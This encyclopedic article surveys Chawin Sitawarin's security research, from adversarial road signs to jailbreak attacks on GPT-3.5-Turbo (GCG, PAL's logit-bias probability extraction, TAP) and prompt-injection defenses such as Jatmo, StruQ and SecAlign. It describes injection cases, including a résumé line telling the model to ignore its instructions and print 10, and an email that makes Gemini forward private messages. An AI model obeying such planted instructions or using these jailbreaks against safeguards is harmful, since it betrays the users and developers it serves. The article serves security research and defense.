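# Chawin Sitawarin's research on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the testing of defenses

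## Sitawarin's career and the attacks under study

Chawin Sitawarin is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence laboratory. He studies the security of machine learning, that is, how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail and what its builders can do about it. His earlier papers mostly concern programs that recognize images. Since late 2023, much of his work has dealt with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

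### Career

Sitawarin studied for a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Princeton University from 2014 to 2018, on a scholarship from the Thai government, and for a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2018 to 2024. David Wagner, a security researcher, was the PhD adviser and co-authored most of Sitawarin's papers from those years.

Sitawarin spent the summer of 2019 at IBM Research, working partly on adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them), and the summer of 2021 at Nokia Bell Labs. From autumn 2021 to spring 2022, Sitawarin was a part-time student researcher at Google under Nicholas Carlini, who had already broken several published defenses, some of them with Wagner. During a summer internship at Google in 2022, Sitawarin worked on protecting a malware classifier.

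Carlini also sat on the committee for Sitawarin's doctoral thesis, *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2024). Two of its three parts propose defenses for image classifiers, and the other presents attacks on commercial language models.

After the doctorate, Sitawarin was a postdoc on a privacy team at Meta, studying what generative models memorize from their training data. Sitawarin then joined Google DeepMind in early 2025 as a research scientist in AI security and privacy. An older copy of Sitawarin's homepage still lists Meta, but papers from May 2025 on list Google DeepMind.

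### Adversarial examples

Most of this research grows out of the discovery of adversarial examples in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case from 2015, which Sitawarin uses to introduce the subject, the attackers added a faint pattern to a photograph. No pixel changed by more than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the two lowest bits of an eight-bit image. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier, trained on a large public collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet, gave it the wrong label.

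Written out, an attacker who starts from an input x looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and ε is a budget for the change. In the photograph, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel and ε is 0.007.

The attacker wants a person to still see the same thing in the altered picture. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers set a budget that caps the size of the change. This works tolerably for pictures and much less well elsewhere. Someone disguising malware needs the malicious part to still run, however many lines of code have changed. An attacker typing into a chatbot has even less reason to hide the change, and some of the most effective additions to a prompt are strings of gibberish.

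### What the attacker can see

How dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker has to work with. Before they measure anything, security researchers try to write a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

White-box attackers can see a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can compute its gradients. For an image, the gradient gives the direction to nudge each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker nudges all the pixels at once, checks that the total change δ is still within a limit ε, and repeats. The goal is to maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, f is the model, y is the correct label and L measures how far the model's output is from y.

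Customers of a commercial model have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), on which Sitawarin was one of five main contributors, distinguishes services that also return the model's numerical scores from those that return only the finished text. Scores are very useful to an attacker because, unlike a series of identical refusals, they can show that a failed attempt came closer than the one before, which helps the attacker choose what to try next.

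An attacker who lacks access to a model's gradients can also use a transfer attack. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another that learned the same task. The usual explanation is that such models have similar boundaries between categories. The attacker can therefore run a white-box attack on an open model, called a proxy model, and send the result to the closed model. According to Sitawarin, a simple transfer attack can reduce the accuracy of any undefended classifier to zero. It may need only one query to the target, so a company cannot stop it by limiting each customer's number of queries.

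Language models may be especially exposed to this. Most have nearly the same design, and developers have trained many open models on conversations with proprietary ones, so attackers can get close imitations of their targets for free. PAL, the attack on commercial language models in Sitawarin's thesis, uses an open model as a proxy in this way.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model has no fixed set of labels to get wrong, so attackers try to cause other kinds of failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its maker's content rules, for instance by explaining how to build a bomb. It involves two parties, the company that made the model and a user who wants what the company forbids.

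Prompt injection involves three parties, which *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a defense paper that Sitawarin co-wrote, lists as the model's provider, the developer who builds an application on the model, and an outside source of data. Only the data source is untrustworthy. The attacker plants an instruction in the data, and if the attack works, the model carries out that instruction in place of the developer's task or alongside it.

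Their example is a program that screens job applications. The developer writes a prompt asking the model to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a résumé meets a job's requirements, such as five years of experience with Java, and the program pastes each applicant's résumé below it. One applicant adds a line at the end of the résumé telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print 10. If the line is in a very small font, a human reader would probably miss it. But the model receives the prompt and the résumé as a single run of text, with no reliable mark of where the employer's words stop and the applicant's begin, so it may well print 10. That would put the applicant at the top of the list without their ever using the model directly.

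Chen and colleagues liken prompt injection to older security faults, such as one in early payphones. These signaled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and a hobbyist known as Captain Crunch worked out that playing it into the handset gave free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed this by carrying signals and speech on separate channels, so that no sound a caller made could pass for a command. StruQ examines whether the same separation is possible in a language model.

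Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the model fetches the poisoned data itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarize unread email. An attacker who knows this habit sends the user an email containing an instruction. Gemini retrieves this email with the others and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the user's private messages to the attacker.

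A model trained to refuse harmful requests generally has no reason to refuse these. Safety training teaches a model to recognize content that is bad in itself, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm. There is nothing bad about the number 10, and users ask for emails to be forwarded all the time. The harm comes from who gave the order and what the application does with the result, neither of which shows in the wording. Shi and colleagues write that "even a perfectly safe model could still follow injected adversarial instructions". They compare the two problems to two questions about a battery: how often it fails by itself, and how easily somebody could make it fail from a distance. A battery that rarely fails by itself may still be easy to sabotage.

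Even Sitawarin's own papers differ on whether a jailbreak is a type of prompt injection. Shi and colleagues count it as "direct" prompt injection because the user types the malicious text straight into the model. *StruQ* treats the two as fundamentally different attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, also separate them, because the user is malicious in a jailbreak, while in prompt injection the user is benign and the environment is malicious. Distinguishing the attacks by the parties involved is more useful, since it shows who needs protecting and from whom.

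### Counting successes

The standard measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. The rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as reaching that goal.

Sitawarin measured the success of jailbreaks in two ways. The strict count credited an attack only if the model repeated a preset opening word for word, such as one agreeing to help and announcing a tutorial. For the other count, two of the researchers read the responses and decided whether any of them was clearly harmful and of real use to an attacker. The model's willingness to help was not enough. When asked for bomb instructions, for example, it sometimes gave a recipe for food and called the ingredients explosive, which the researchers marked as a failed attack. On one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same attack scored 18 percent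 by the strict count and 84 percent by the human one.

Prompt injection needs different rules for success. In *StruQ*, an attack succeeds if the response obeys the planted instruction, whether or not the model also does its intended task. Shi and colleagues count an attack on Gemini as successful only if the model makes the function call that sends the private data to the attacker. Writing out the text of such a call does not count. So a model with a 10 percent attack success rate in one paper may be more vulnerable than a model with a 30 percent rate in another. Percentages are safest to compare within a single experiment, where the attack, the test cases and the rule for success stay the same.

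### Static and adaptive attacks

Even a carefully counted ASR is little evidence of how well a defense works if the attack was poor. A static attack is a fixed input that testers reuse whatever the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defense. In an early case, chatbot developers tried to switch off a model's web browsing by adding a short instruction to its prompt, and attackers soon learned to add an instruction that switched it back on. A test set compiled before the developers' change would not have contained the attackers' instruction, so the defense would have passed.

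Static tests are popular because they are easy to run, and they are sensible for many purposes in machine learning. If a speech recognizer handles 95 percent of a fair sample of recordings, it will probably handle about 95 percent of the next batch too. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and once one phrasing works, the attacker can use it every time, even if thousands of others failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore hold that a defense should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design and has no artificial limit on computing power. They take this standard from cryptography, where a proof of security has to cover every attacker within stated limits, including those nobody has thought of yet.

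In image research, leading conferences published defenses against adversarial examples that soon fell to variants of simple, known attacks. Some of these defenses had only flattened the gradients that the usual attack relies on, so the attack failed even though successful inputs still existed. The field eventually settled on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for testing image classifiers. Language models have no equivalent. An algorithm that needs little compute beats any human at attacking image classifiers, but expert humans still find ways past language models where algorithms have failed, and their expertise can't be downloaded and run like software.

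Despite these warnings, most evaluations still rely on fixed lists of known injections, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, a language model acted as the attacker and revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks run against nine defense set-ups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary program code to check the model's output before it was sent, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but the task was to guard particular secrets, and a program can search for a secret far more easily than it can tell whether a job applicant deserves a 10. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacking model by trial and reward, also found leading prompt-injection defenses still vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

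*The Attacker Moves Second* judges defenses by the strongest attacker, which is in slight tension with the thesis Sitawarin had written a year earlier. There, Sitawarin called white-box attacks unrealistic, since companies keep their weights secret, and urged researchers to defend against specific threats that real attackers can carry out. The positions are compatible if "strongest" means strongest within a stated threat model, for example a patient attacker who knows how the defense works but can only send queries. They still differ over cost. Sitawarin reports the dollar cost of a successful jailbreak in the thesis as one measure of the threat, while Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave cost out and hold that a defense is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. A company that mainly wants to keep out opportunists could still reasonably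 care about the dollar cost.

An attack study can show that the tested models have a weakness and roughly what is needed to exploit it. A defense study can show how much a change to the model or the system lowers the success of the tested attacks. Outside testers can show that a defense breaks, but if they fail to break it, their result shows only that they did not find a way in with the effort they made.

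## Experiments that attack: from road signs to language model APIs

Sitawarin's earliest attack papers come from Princeton and concern the cameras of self-driving cars, which have to recognize traffic signs. Other researchers had already altered real signs so that a classifier misread them. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) instead started with objects that are not traffic signs, such as company logos.

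A classifier trained on 43 kinds of traffic sign has no label for "none of these", so it gives even a logo one of the 43 labels. Normally this does little harm, because the classifier has low confidence in the label and the label changes between video frames, so the car's software can discard it. The researchers altered logos so that the classifier consistently gave them a particular label, such as "Stop", with high confidence.

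### Signs by the roadside

A pattern that works as a computer file often fails once somebody prints it and films it from a moving car. In the full version of the study, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, dealt with this by searching for a change δ that works on many simulated views at once. They minimized

(c/B) · Σ F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L),

where x is the original picture and M is a mask that confines the change to the sign. Each of the B functions τᵢ randomly alters the brightness, angle or size, and F is low when the classifier prefers the attacker's label. The last term keeps the change small, but gives no reward for shrinking it below L, because printing would wipe out a very faint pattern. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims.

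For the road test, they printed two signs of each kind as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole and drove toward them at about 16 kilometers an hour with a camera behind the windshield. The software gave custom signs, plain discs with colored shapes or words on them, the attackers' chosen label in 96.51 percent of the frames in which it detected a sign. For altered logos, the figure was 52.50 percent. The abstract of *Rogue Signs* gives a success rate above 95 percent, but logos reached only 56.60 percent in that paper's road test.

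The researchers had also picked these signs because they did well in simulation. When they ran the same footage through a second classifier, the best custom sign succeeded in 97.71 percent of frames. Yet in digital tests, only 3.33 percent of the custom signs fooled that classifier. An attacker needs only one sign that works, so the road test fairly demonstrates the danger, but it is a poor guide to how often such signs work.

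In digital tests, adversarial training cut the success rate of altered traffic signs from 54.34 to 2.53 percent, and that of altered logos from 85.71 to 11.42 percent. Altered logos still succeeded over four times as often, probably because the training had used only altered traffic signs. Another attack in the same paper uses a sign printed behind a sheet of ridged lenses, so that it shows one picture to the driver and another to a camera at a different height. Adversarial training could not stop this attack because the classifier correctly identifies what the camera sees.

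Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) extended the logo idea to 11 networks and three image collections in *Better the Devil you Know*, on which Sitawarin was fourth author. They called the altered images out-of-distribution adversarial examples because the starting images were of a kind absent from the training data. Detectors for unfamiliar images caught close to 85 percent of ordinary ones but missed up to 99.8 percent of the altered ones. Classifiers with defenses assigned the attacker's chosen label to the new examples up to four times as often as to conventional ones. Adding a few of the new examples to the training images made the classifiers more robust, even against kinds of unfamiliar image not used in that training.

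### Classifiers without gradients

The usual white-box attack needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier finds the k stored training examples most similar to a new input and takes a majority vote of their labels. Each example either gets a vote or doesn't, so the output changes in jumps and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

Other researchers had proposed a defense called deep k-nearest neighbors, which applies this vote to the values that a neural network computes at each of its layers. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a smooth curve so that they could use gradients to move an image toward stored examples of the wrong class. They tested this attack on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 98.83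 to 17.44 percent, while an earlier attack by the defense's designers had lowered it only to 88.91 percent under the same limit. But a limit of 0.2 is loose, and a few of the altered digits might mislead a person too.

This attack chose which stored examples to aim for at the start and never revised the choice. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) updated the choice as the image changed, and fooled every model they tested with smaller changes than before. One of those models was their own defense from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which takes its nearest-neighbor vote at a single late layer of the network.

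Sitawarin and Wagner measured robustness by the average size of the change needed to fool a model. An adversarially trained network scored 2.83 without voting. With their voting scheme added, such a network scored 2.93 against the old attack but only 2.30 against the new one. In the end, none of the nearest-neighbor defenses beat adversarial training alone, though they could have concluded that theirs did if they had used only the old attack.

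### What happens before the classifier

Most of these experiments fed images straight to a classifier, but a commercial system usually shrinks, crops or compresses an image first. This hinders a black-box attacker who sees only the final label and has to make small changes and watch for the label to flip. If the system crops off the edges of a photograph, the attacker learns nothing from a query that changes only the edges.

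In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Sitawarin, Florian Tramèr and Carlini found that a single preprocessing step, such as resizing an image, made leading attacks up to seven times less effective. But their method could identify the step in a few hundred queries, and an attack that took the step into account worked as well as it did on the classifier alone. So a system that appears robust because it resizes its images may only have faced attackers who didn't try to identify that step.

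Preprocessing also affects how well attacks transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) covers face-recognition systems that use different programs to find the face in a picture. Attacks that accounted for these differences transferred better, with almost the same amount of visible noise.

### From pixels to tokens

By early 2024, commercial language models had become the obvious black-box targets, and the best automatic attack on open ones was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou and colleagues had introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for the wording of the suffix that makes a chosen reply most probable. In symbols, it looks for the x that maximizes

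log P(y | p + x),

where p is the request, x is a suffix of fixed length, and y is the start of a reply that agrees to help. The idea is that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can only swap one token for another and cannot make tiny changes as with pixels. For each position in the suffix, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which 256 swaps are most promising. It draws 512 random swaps from those shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix, keeps the best one and repeats. Over 500 rounds, that makes 256,000 trials. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, these would have cost about $18 for a single harmful request, and OpenAI's customers could not get the gradients that GCG needs.

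Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, got around both problems with a proxy model, as attackers of image classifiers had done before them. PAL stands for Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs. The attacker begins with a suffix that already works on the proxy, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute gradients on the proxy and use them to generate 128 candidate suffixes.
2. Score all 128 on the proxy and keep the best 32.
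3. Send those 32 to the target model and estimate how probable each one makes the chosen reply.
4. Start the next round from the suffix that did best on the target.
5. If desired, retrain the proxy on the target's replies, so that it imitates the target more closely on suffixes like these.

### Reading hidden probabilities

Estimating those probabilities was the hard part, because OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned them for only the five most likely next tokens. When the request is harmful, those five often don't include a word of agreement. But the API let customers add a fixed bonus, called a logit bias, to the score of any token. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore sent a query twice, once normally and once with a bonus large enough to bring the token they wanted into the top five.

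The bonus alters every probability, because they have to add up to one. What it does to the gap between two tokens is simpler. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the wanted token and the likeliest ordinary token changes by exactly the size of the bonus, b. This gives

log p(wanted) = log p(top) + log p′(wanted) − log p′(top) − b,

where p′ is a probability from the query with the bonus. Suppose the top token has a log probability of −0.1 in the normal query. With a bonus of 30, the wanted token rises to about 0 and the old top token drops to −18. The wanted token's original log probability is then −0.1 + 0 + 18 − 30 = −12.1, or about 1 in 180,000. The model would practically never say it, but the attacker can now tell whether the next suffix improves the odds to 1 in 90,000.

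Using this method on every token of every candidate would have been far too slow. The chosen replies averaged about 18 tokens, so with two queries per token and 32 candidates, one round would need 18 × 2 × 32 = 1,152 queries. The researchers allowed themselves 25,000 queries per harmful request, enough for 21 full rounds.

They saved queries by checking replies one token at a time. They dropped a candidate as soon as it failed to produce the wanted token, provided that another candidate still matched the wanted reply. The probability of each later token is conditional on the earlier ones having appeared, so there is little point in measuring the tenth token of a reply that the model will not begin. They needed the query with the bonus only when all the remaining candidates failed at the same token. This shortcut can discard the suffix that would have scored best over the whole reply, but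 it leaves enough queries for many more rounds.

### How well PAL worked

The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled. The researchers compared PAL with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, in which one language model writes attack prompts for another. TAP, which needs no probabilities, discards the prompts that look unlikely to work, sends the rest to the target, and has the attacking model refine them based on the replies.

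The targets were the June (0613) and November (1106) 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama-2-7B, an open model that the researchers treated as if it were behind OpenAI's API. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack produced a clearly harmful reply, with the average cost per success in brackets.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo (June) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
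| TAP | 4% ($3.85) | 80% ($1.34) | 58% ($1.68) |
| PAL, proxy not retrained | 48% ($1.54) | 78% ($0.24) | 70% ($0.53) |
| PAL, proxy retrained | 42% ($1.93) | 84% ($0.40) | 74% ($0.88) |

In the abstract, Sitawarin and colleagues compare PAL's success rates of 84 percent on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 48 percent on Llama-2-7B with "4% for the current state of the art". The 4 percent is TAP's result on Llama-2-7B only. On the June version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, TAP reached 80 percent, so PAL's lead was two requests out of 50. Even that lead is doubtful, because the two attacks were checked differently. The TAP figure comes from TAP's developers, who checked by hand only the reply that a judging model had rated highest. For PAL, Sitawarin and colleagues read the replies from every round, which gives an attack more chances to count as a success.

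The November comparison is better evidence, since the researchers ran TAP themselves and read all of its replies. PAL succeeded on 37 requests and TAP on 29, with TAP costing about twice as much per success. On Llama-2-7B, PAL succeeded on 24 requests and TAP on 2, so anyone who had tested that model with TAP alone would have thought it nearly immune. That gap is probably too wide for the difference in scoring to explain.

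Retraining the proxy is less clearly worthwhile. With retraining, the attack succeeded on three more requests against one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and two more against the other, but on three fewer against Llama-2-7B, and it cost more in all three cases.

Sitawarin and colleagues also thought the replies posed no immediate threat. The instructions for making a bomb were too vague for a non-expert to follow and less useful than a web search. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or were toning down their answers. The success rates therefore measure how often the attack got past a model's training to refuse, and are weak evidence of how much harm a criminal could do with the replies.

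### How much the gradients mattered

The same paper presents GCG++, an improved white-box attack. In 500 rounds, it got Llama-2-7B to repeat the chosen reply word for word for 80 percent of requests, compared with 56 percent for GCG. Much of the gain came from adding a space to the start of the target reply. Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its replies with a space, so this made the search much easier than with the original GCG, whose target began with a word. GCG's weaker result had therefore made the model look more robust than it was, as the weaker attack had done for the nearest-neighbor defenses.

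The researchers then removed the gradients from GCG++ and picked the token swaps at random. After 1,000 rounds this version still reached 78 percent, well ahead of the original GCG with gradients. They reported 94 percent for full GCG++, though a table in their appendix lists 88. They concluded that gradients are only moderately useful for this kind of attack. Most of its success comes from trying many suffixes and measuring each one accurately.

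Gradients matter more when queries are limited. The researchers made a black-box version of the random search, called RAL (Random-Search Attack on LLMs), which is PAL without the proxy. Within 25,000 queries, RAL succeeded on 26 percent of requests on Llama-2-7B, compared with 48 percent for PAL, but it was much cheaper, at $0.60 per success.

### Limits of the method

PAL depends on an API that returns probabilities and accepts a logit bias. When the paper came out in February 2024, OpenAI's chat API offered both, while Anthropic's API and Google's Gemini API offered neither. The models tested are also old now, and the percentages do not carry over to the models companies sell today.

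A company could block PAL by withdrawing the two features, but customers who use them for honest purposes would lose them too. Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out that this would not stop TAP, which works from the text of the replies. They considered attacks like TAP inherently limited, because a language model proposes only the sort of text it would normally write, while a real attacker can type anything. Sitawarin's later work is more favorable to using language models this way, and the search-based attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) has one propose the candidates.

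PAL is also conspicuous because it sends so many queries, many of which differ by only a token or so. With retraining, it needed about 6,100 queries on average for a successful attack on the November version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, while TAP needed 29. The researchers suggested that a provider might look for runs of similar queries, make its model less like the open ones, or train it against transfer attacks, a defense Sitawarin had already tried with image classifiers. They did not know whether any of these measures would work for language models.

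## Experiments that defend: from image classifiers to prompt injection

Adversarial training is the most effective defense that image researchers have found. At each step, the trainers attack the current model and then adjust its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. They look for the weights that minimize, on average over all training images, the same error L that a white-box attacker tries to maximize. This training makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an undefended network labels 80.4 percent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.0 percent for the best adversarially trained network of the same design.

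Several of Sitawarin's image defenses try to reduce that drawback. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) used a curriculum, which starts training on easy cases and moves on to harder ones. They found that this smooths the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) built a network that first marks out an object's parts and then uses them to identify the object. At the same level of robustness, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images than a standard network. But the training images need labeled parts, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) points out that the tests covered only small image collections that suit the method.

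PubDef defends against a weaker attacker, who can use transfer attacks from public models but cannot train a model or make many queries. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on attacks transferred from just three public models, then tested it on attacks from 24 models, using 11 methods. It kept 62 percent accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36 percent for the best adversarially trained model, and lost only about two points of accuracy on unaltered images. PubDef therefore avoids most of the usual loss of accuracy, but only for a company that can stop query-based attacks by other means.

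### Jatmo: one model for each task

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Wagner's group at Berkeley with Sitawarin as third author, attributes prompt injection partly to instruction tuning. A base model learns only to continue text, and companies then use instruction tuning to train it to follow requests. According to the paper, the model learns during this tuning to follow instructions wherever they appear.

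Jatmo skips the second stage. The developer picks one task, such as summarizing product reviews, and collects a few hundred inputs for it. An ordinary model, GPT-3.5-Turbo in the experiments, receives the prompt with each input and writes the answers. This model is vulnerable to injection, but no attacker has touched these inputs. The developer then fine-tunes a base model (trains it further) on the inputs and answers, without the prompt. The finished model takes reviews without a prompt and outputs a summary, so it should treat an instruction hidden in a review as part of the text to summarize.

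The researchers tried this on seven tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. The quality of the Jatmo models' answers stayed within 2 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The best injections succeeded 87 percent of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5 percent of the time against the Jatmo models. Two of the 23,400 attacked inputs succeeded.

That count was strict, since the model had to print only the attacker's word. The researchers therefore also read the outputs for one task, news summarization, and found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts. The choice of attacks is a bigger weakness, because someone attacking a Jatmo model would pick injections that work on Jatmo. Ten of the 13 injections used on each task came from a public hacking competition, and the researchers picked them because they worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

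In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) at the University of Galway independently tested the Jatmo approach. They built three Jatmo-style models for summarizing reviews and attacked them with an adapted version of HouYi, a tool that generates and recombines injections. The average attack success rate ranged from 9.7 to 25 percent, against 100 percent for a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fine-tuned on the same data. Some injections worked by mentioning code, which led the model to write programs, and others by mixing languages.

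Suri and McCrae suspect that base models learn to follow some instructions from the tutorials and how-to pages in their training text. If so, Jatmo's premise is only roughly true, because a model without instruction tuning can still follow some instructions. Their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because they used different base models and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's word appeared at the end of an otherwise normal summary.

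Jatmo's main drawback is that a developer needs a separate model for every prompt. A company that runs one prompt millions of times can accept this, and may even save money, because a smaller model is often good enough for a single task. Jatmo is useless for a chatbot, where people type a new request each time.

### StruQ: separating the prompt from the data

StruQ aims to protect a model that can still do any task. Chen and colleagues changed how an application sends text to the model and how the model learns to read it.

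The application supplies its prompt and its data separately. A program called the front end joins them, putting markers before the instruction, the data and the reply. The markers are made of reserved tokens, which the model processes differently from ordinary words that look similar.

An attacker could still try to type the markers into the data, so the front end deletes any that appear there. Deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves another "ab", and an attacker could hide a marker in the same way, so the filter runs until the text stops changing.

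Markers are no use unless the model respects them, which is the purpose of the training. Chen and colleagues took a standard collection of instructions, data and good replies, and divided it as follows:

- They left 50 percent of the examples unchanged, so that the model stays useful.
- In 25 percent, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
- In the other 25 percent, they added a fake reply and then another instruction, with imitation markers, as if the first task were over and a new one had begun.

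Examples that had no data part stayed clean whichever group they fell into. In every case, the correct answer was the reply to the original instruction. Training minimizes

−log p(y | x),

where x is the whole input and y is that reply.

The planted instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model could tell them apart only by position, not by style. BIPIA, an earlier defense by other researchers, used planted instructions from a different source. Chen and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to ignore a certain kind of instruction rather than any instruction in a certain place. In their tests, BIPIA also halved the model's score for usefulness.

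They tested StruQ on 208 cases that each contained a planted instruction to print a particular word. Without a defense, the fake-reply attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. With StruQ, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. The researchers also tried to get past their own filter with slightly altered text, such as markers with a typo or different capitalization, which worked at most 1 percent of the time. In a standard comparison of answer quality, Llama's score hardly changed and Mistral's fell by about one point.

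Automated attacks succeeded much more often. On Llama, StruQ cut TAP's success rate from 97 to 9 percent, but GCG's only from 97 to 58 percent. On Mistral with StruQ, TAP still succeeded 36 percent of the time and GCG 56 percent. Chen and colleagues call StruQ "not yet fully secure".

They think these attacks succeed because each injection is tailored to the task. For example, when the real instruction was to run some code, TAP inserted a line that printed the attacker's word. StruQ's training examples paired tasks and injections at random, so the model had rarely seen an injection that looked like part of the task.

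StruQ's filter guarantees that an attacker cannot forge the markers that separate the prompt from the data, much as a separate signaling channel kept phone callers from forging control tones. The guarantee covers only the markers, because the model still reads the prompt and the data as one stream and ignores instructions in the data only to the extent that it was trained to.

### SecAlign: learning which reply to avoid

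SecAlign builds on StruQ, and AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) presents the two defenses together. Sitawarin is not an author of the SecAlign paper but is thanked in its acknowledgments for discussions and comments. Sizhe Chen led both projects, and Wagner worked on both.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that StruQ's training is incomplete because it raises the probability of the right reply without directly lowering that of the reply the attacker wants. In a classifier with 43 labels, making the right label more likely must make the wrong ones less likely. But a language model can write so many different replies that raising the probability of the right one may hardly affect the attacker's.

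SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of replies to the same injected input x. One reply, y₊, answers the real instruction, and the other, y₋, answers the planted one. Nobody has to write the bad replies, because each planted instruction comes from a collection that already includes its answer. The method, called preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] ),

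where π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts.

Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training leaves the log probability of the good reply unchanged and lowers that of the bad one by 20, the bracket becomes 20, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss drops to 0.13. Comparing with π₀ also helps keep the model from drifting too far from its old behavior. Without that comparison, raising one probability and lowering the other tends to produce incoherent text. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the bad reply was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

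The researchers compared StruQ and SecAlign on five models. GCG succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time without a defense, 4 to 60 percent with StruQ, and 0 to 14 percent with SecAlign. According to the abstract, SecAlign reduces success rates to below 10 percent, but the rate on Llama-7B was 14 percent.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, GCG succeeded against StruQ only 4 percent of the time. AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write the suffixes, succeeded 45 percent of the time against StruQ and 8 percent against SecAlign on the same model. Even GCG, used alone, is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

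A low ASR can also be misleading if the model no longer answers real instructions. In a larger test with 9,100 different injections, StruQ's ASR was at most 2.1 percent and SecAlign's at most 11.0 percent. But on a quality scale where the undefended model scored 50, SecAlign scored 46.6 and StruQ 18.9. StruQ scored so low because its model often answered neither the injected instruction nor the real one.

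A defended model also has to handle instructions that are legitimate data. If it is asked to rewrite a wordy sentence that is a command, it should rewrite the command rather than obey it. In 50 outputs that the researchers checked by hand, the undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct did this 16 percent of the time and the SecAlign version 52 percent.

Adversarial training on images searches for the worst change at every step, while SecAlign and StruQ prepare simple injections in advance by joining pieces of text. Running GCG takes over half an hour per example, and the researchers estimate that using it throughout training would take thousands of hours of processor time even on a small data set. Both defenses therefore depend on resistance to simple attacks carrying over to more sophisticated ones.

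### DefensiveTokens: protection that developers can switch off

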